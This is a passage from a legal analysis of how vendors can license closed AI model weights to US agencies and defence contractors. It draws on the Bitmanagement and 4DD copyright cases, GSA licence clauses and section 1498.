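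The Navy began the wider installation in July 2013, and the software eventually reached more than 429,000 computers. Each copy consisted of a desktop program and a browser plug-in, and Flexera never tracked the plug-in. The Navy bought no more licences, and Bitmanagement sued in 2016.

The trial judge rejected Bitmanagement's copyright claim against the Navy because emails showed that the company had agreed to the installations. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit accepted that Bitmanagement had agreed, but held that its permission depended on the Navy tracking use of the software. A customer that breaks an ordinary promise in a licence normally faces only a contract claim, but if it fails to meet a condition of the permission, its copies can infringe copyright. The Navy had not met the tracking condition, so it had to pay.

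Bitmanagement asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85.9 million. The trial judge instead estimated what the two sides would have agreed in 2013. The Navy would have needed licences for 597 individual users, and would have bought 100 more that staff could share:

597 × $200 + 100 × $350 = $154,400

This comes to about 36 cents per copy. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) because the law compensates the owner's loss, and the two sides would have agreed on a price based mainly on use. Bitmanagement was also in a weak bargaining position, with falling revenue and few other customers for the program. The trial judge was open to charging the Navy for the convenience of having the program everywhere, but Bitmanagement never estimated what that convenience was worth.

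Pricing by use would suit a vendor of weights badly, because even an unused copy of a closed model could be stolen, whereas an unused copy of a 3D viewer does its maker little harm. The licence should therefore set a fee for every stored copy. The Federal Circuit distinguished an earlier case, in which the owner recovered money for unused copies, on the ground that the licence there set a fee for each copy.

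The Navy produced usage logs for only two of the three years, so the judge used the higher of the two yearly figures, 224 users, for the missing year. A vendor that needs to know who opened the weights couldn't replace missing logs with an estimate of how many people used the model.

### Health records and deleted copies

The second dispute concerned TETRA, a program that 4DD Holdings sold to the Department of Defense to combine health records from different databases. In September 2013 the government licensed its main component for 64 processor cores, at $10,447 each, and a programming tool called Studio for 50 users. The licence allowed one backup copy.

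4DD's TETRA software could normally alert the company when someone activated a copy, but the government couldn't allow these alerts on its networks. So 4DD had to "rely on the honesty of the government", as a defence official put it in an email. According to the Court of Federal Claims' *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2023), 4DD built a website where the government could report its installations, but the official responsible for tracking them never looked at it. She asked the project's chief engineer whether he needed more licences, and assumed he was within the limit. Neither told Systems Made Simple, the contractor adapting TETRA, that the licence restricted copying.

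The contractor's engineers copied TETRA whenever they backed up a machine, cloned one or sent new code to a government test centre. 4DD worked out from the government's own reports that the project was using at least 68 cores too many, and asked for payment. While the official was trying to count the copies, the chief engineer ordered staff to delete those in the test centre, citing "a license issue". The two officials then told 4DD that they had "verified" 64 cores there, though she had made up the number as a placeholder and he had never looked.

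In March 2015 the government paid about $1.7 million for 168 extra cores, and 4DD gave up any further claims. 4DD sued that August and learned about the deletions only during the lawsuit. The judge found that the government had deliberately destroyed the copies in the test centre and the data on the contractor's laptops, some of it months after the lawsuit began. He ordered the government to pay about $1.1 million of 4DD's legal costs. He also cancelled the 2015 settlement because 4DD had relied on a false count.

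With much of the direct evidence gone, 4DD's expert reconstructed the copying from about two million documents. The judge accepted his count for TETRA's main component:

| Type of copy | Copies | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|
| Installed on virtual machines | 162 | 1,296 |
| Software updates | 7,223 | 29,308 |
| Sent to the test centre or stored in its library | 375 | 2,880 |
| Backups | 34,264 | 235,722 |
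| Temporary copies in memory | 5,006 | 21,128 |
| Total | 47,030 | 290,334 |

Only 162 of the 47,030 copies were ordinary installations. Most of the gap between 168 cores and 290,334 therefore comes from how the expert counted, since backing up an eight-core machine 100 times adds 800 cores to the total. The government argued against counting copies that couldn't run, but the judge found no support for that in copyright law. If copyright covers weights, a compressed model on a backup tape would presumably count too.

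4DD wanted $3 billion to $5 billion, based on its prices per core. The judge awarded $12.7 million, again by estimating what the two sides would have agreed to. He priced backups at 20% of the fee for the other stored copies and awarded nothing for temporary copies.

In July 2026, the Federal Circuit approved this method in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) but cancelled the award and sent the case back for a new calculation. The trial judge had reduced the price partly because the department later abandoned TETRA, which nobody could have foreseen in 2013. He had also set the $150,000 for Studio at the level of damages for wilful infringement, but section 1498 doesn't allow punitive damages against the government. In September, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* that 4DD had asked the full appeal court to reconsider, so the final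 sum was still undecided.

The appeal ruling also weakens the advice to charge for every stored copy. 4DD had agreed prices with the government, but the court held that those prices don't automatically apply when the customer uses the software in ways the licence didn't envisage. A vendor of weights would have a better chance of charging for copies if the licence set a price for each kind the vendor expects, including backups and test versions.

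In both cases, network security rules prevented the vendor from monitoring its software in the usual way, and they are likely to do the same for a closed model on a military network. As with an audit of a bank, the customer should stop deleting copies before the count starts. The count should also cover contractors' laboratories and the devices that carry files between networks, and any settlement should lapse if the count proves false.

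### Licence terms that an agency can't accept

Many licences require the customer to indemnify the vendor, but US agencies generally can't agree to this. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress hasn't provided, and nobody knows in advance what an open-ended indemnity will cost. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.232-39 Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013) makes such clauses unenforceable against the government. *Interim Rule Addressing Open-Ended Indemnity and Unauthorized Obligations Is Now Final*, by the law firm Jackson Kelly, describes an exception for indemnities that a statute expressly authorises. Cohere's broad indemnity would probably be unenforceable against a federal agency.

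The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies buy from, has a stricter version. Its *552.232-39 Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2018) also covers promises to pay future fees, penalties, interest and legal costs if they would break the same Act. A promise to pay a fixed sum of millions for a leak could be unenforceable under this clause unless the agency had set the money aside. An agency can still agree to a known price for a known number of servers, and a court can still award damages if the agency breaks the contract.

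GSA also adds its own wording to the vendor's licence when the user is an agency. The General Services Administration's *552.232-78 Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018) changes several terms that matter for custody:

| Subject | A vendor's usual term | Under the GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law | Ontario for Cohere, France or California for Mistral AI | US federal law |
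| Cost of an audit | Mistral AI's customer pays if the findings indicate a breach | The vendor pays |
| Disputed charges after an audit | The customer owes the missing fees | The agency owes nothing until the dispute is over |
| Suspension | Mistral AI may suspend access for any breach | The vendor must generally keep performing while it pursues a claim |
| Confidential information after the contract | Mistral AI's customer deletes the weights within seven days | The agency may keep what the law or its record-keeping rules require, but must keep it confidential |

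The limits on suspending a licence and the agency's record-keeping rules are probably the changes that matter most. A vendor that finds its model on an unprotected server can complain but can't simply suspend the agency's licence. After the licence ends, the agency could argue that its record-keeping rules require it to keep backup tapes containing the weights.

A vendor can't avoid these changes with a click-through agreement. Under General Services Administration terms, an official who clicks "I agree" doesn't bind the government to a forbidden payment clause. Negotiating harder won't help much either. In a 2021 notice about similar rules, the US Environmental Protection Agency described the outcome of such negotiations as "generally predetermined by rule of law".

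The GSA clause doesn't apply to every federal purchase. For example, TETRA's reseller listed it on a purchasing contract that NASA manages, so a vendor has to check the rules for each sale. The rules for AI may also change. In March 2026, GSA proposed a clause for AI systems that would expand the government's data rights, according to LexBlog.

### When a defence contractor holds the weights

A defence contractor that licenses a model for its own business, such as drafting internal reports, is in much the same position as a bank. The vendor can sue it in an ordinary court, ask for an injunction and enforce the indemnity. Having the government as its main customer doesn't give the contractor the government's legal protection.

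If a contractor copies the model for a government project with the government's "authorization or consent", section 1498 allows the copyright owner to sue only the United States for infringement. In the TETRA case, Systems Made Simple made the copies, but the judge held that the government had authorised or consented to them, so 4DD's claim was against the government.

The government can consent to infringement in the contract or through its conduct. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, notes that consent can also be implied if the government's conditions make the infringement inevitable. Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* describes a patent case in which the court distinguished use necessary to meet the government's specifications from use the contractor chose independently. By analogy, the government would probably be responsible if it required a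 backup of the model at a second site, but probably not if an engineer took the model home on a laptop for convenience.

| Who holds the weights, and why | Copyright claim | Contract claim | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency | Against the United States, for money | Against the United States, if the vendor has a contract with it | Generally no |
| A contractor, for an authorised government project | Against the United States, for money | Against the contractor, if it signed the licence | Not for infringement, but perhaps for breach of contract |
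| A contractor, for its own business | Against the contractor | Against the contractor | Yes, if a judge agrees |

A contract claim is the vendor's best protection when a contractor works on a government project. Section 1498 covers infringement, so a contractor that itself promised to keep the weights confidential should still be liable for breaking that promise. The vendor should therefore have the contractor sign the licence in its own name, even if the agency is paying.

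A contractor may also use one copy for both government work and its own business, so after a leak the vendor might not know whom to sue. Under the U.S. Code, the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim if the vendor already has a lawsuit pending elsewhere over the same matter against someone who was acting under government authority. A vendor that sued the contractor first might have to drop that case and start again, after losing part of its three years to sue. Sending the agency a written claim early would stop that period from running, and requiring a separate copy for each use would make it easier to tell which one leaked.
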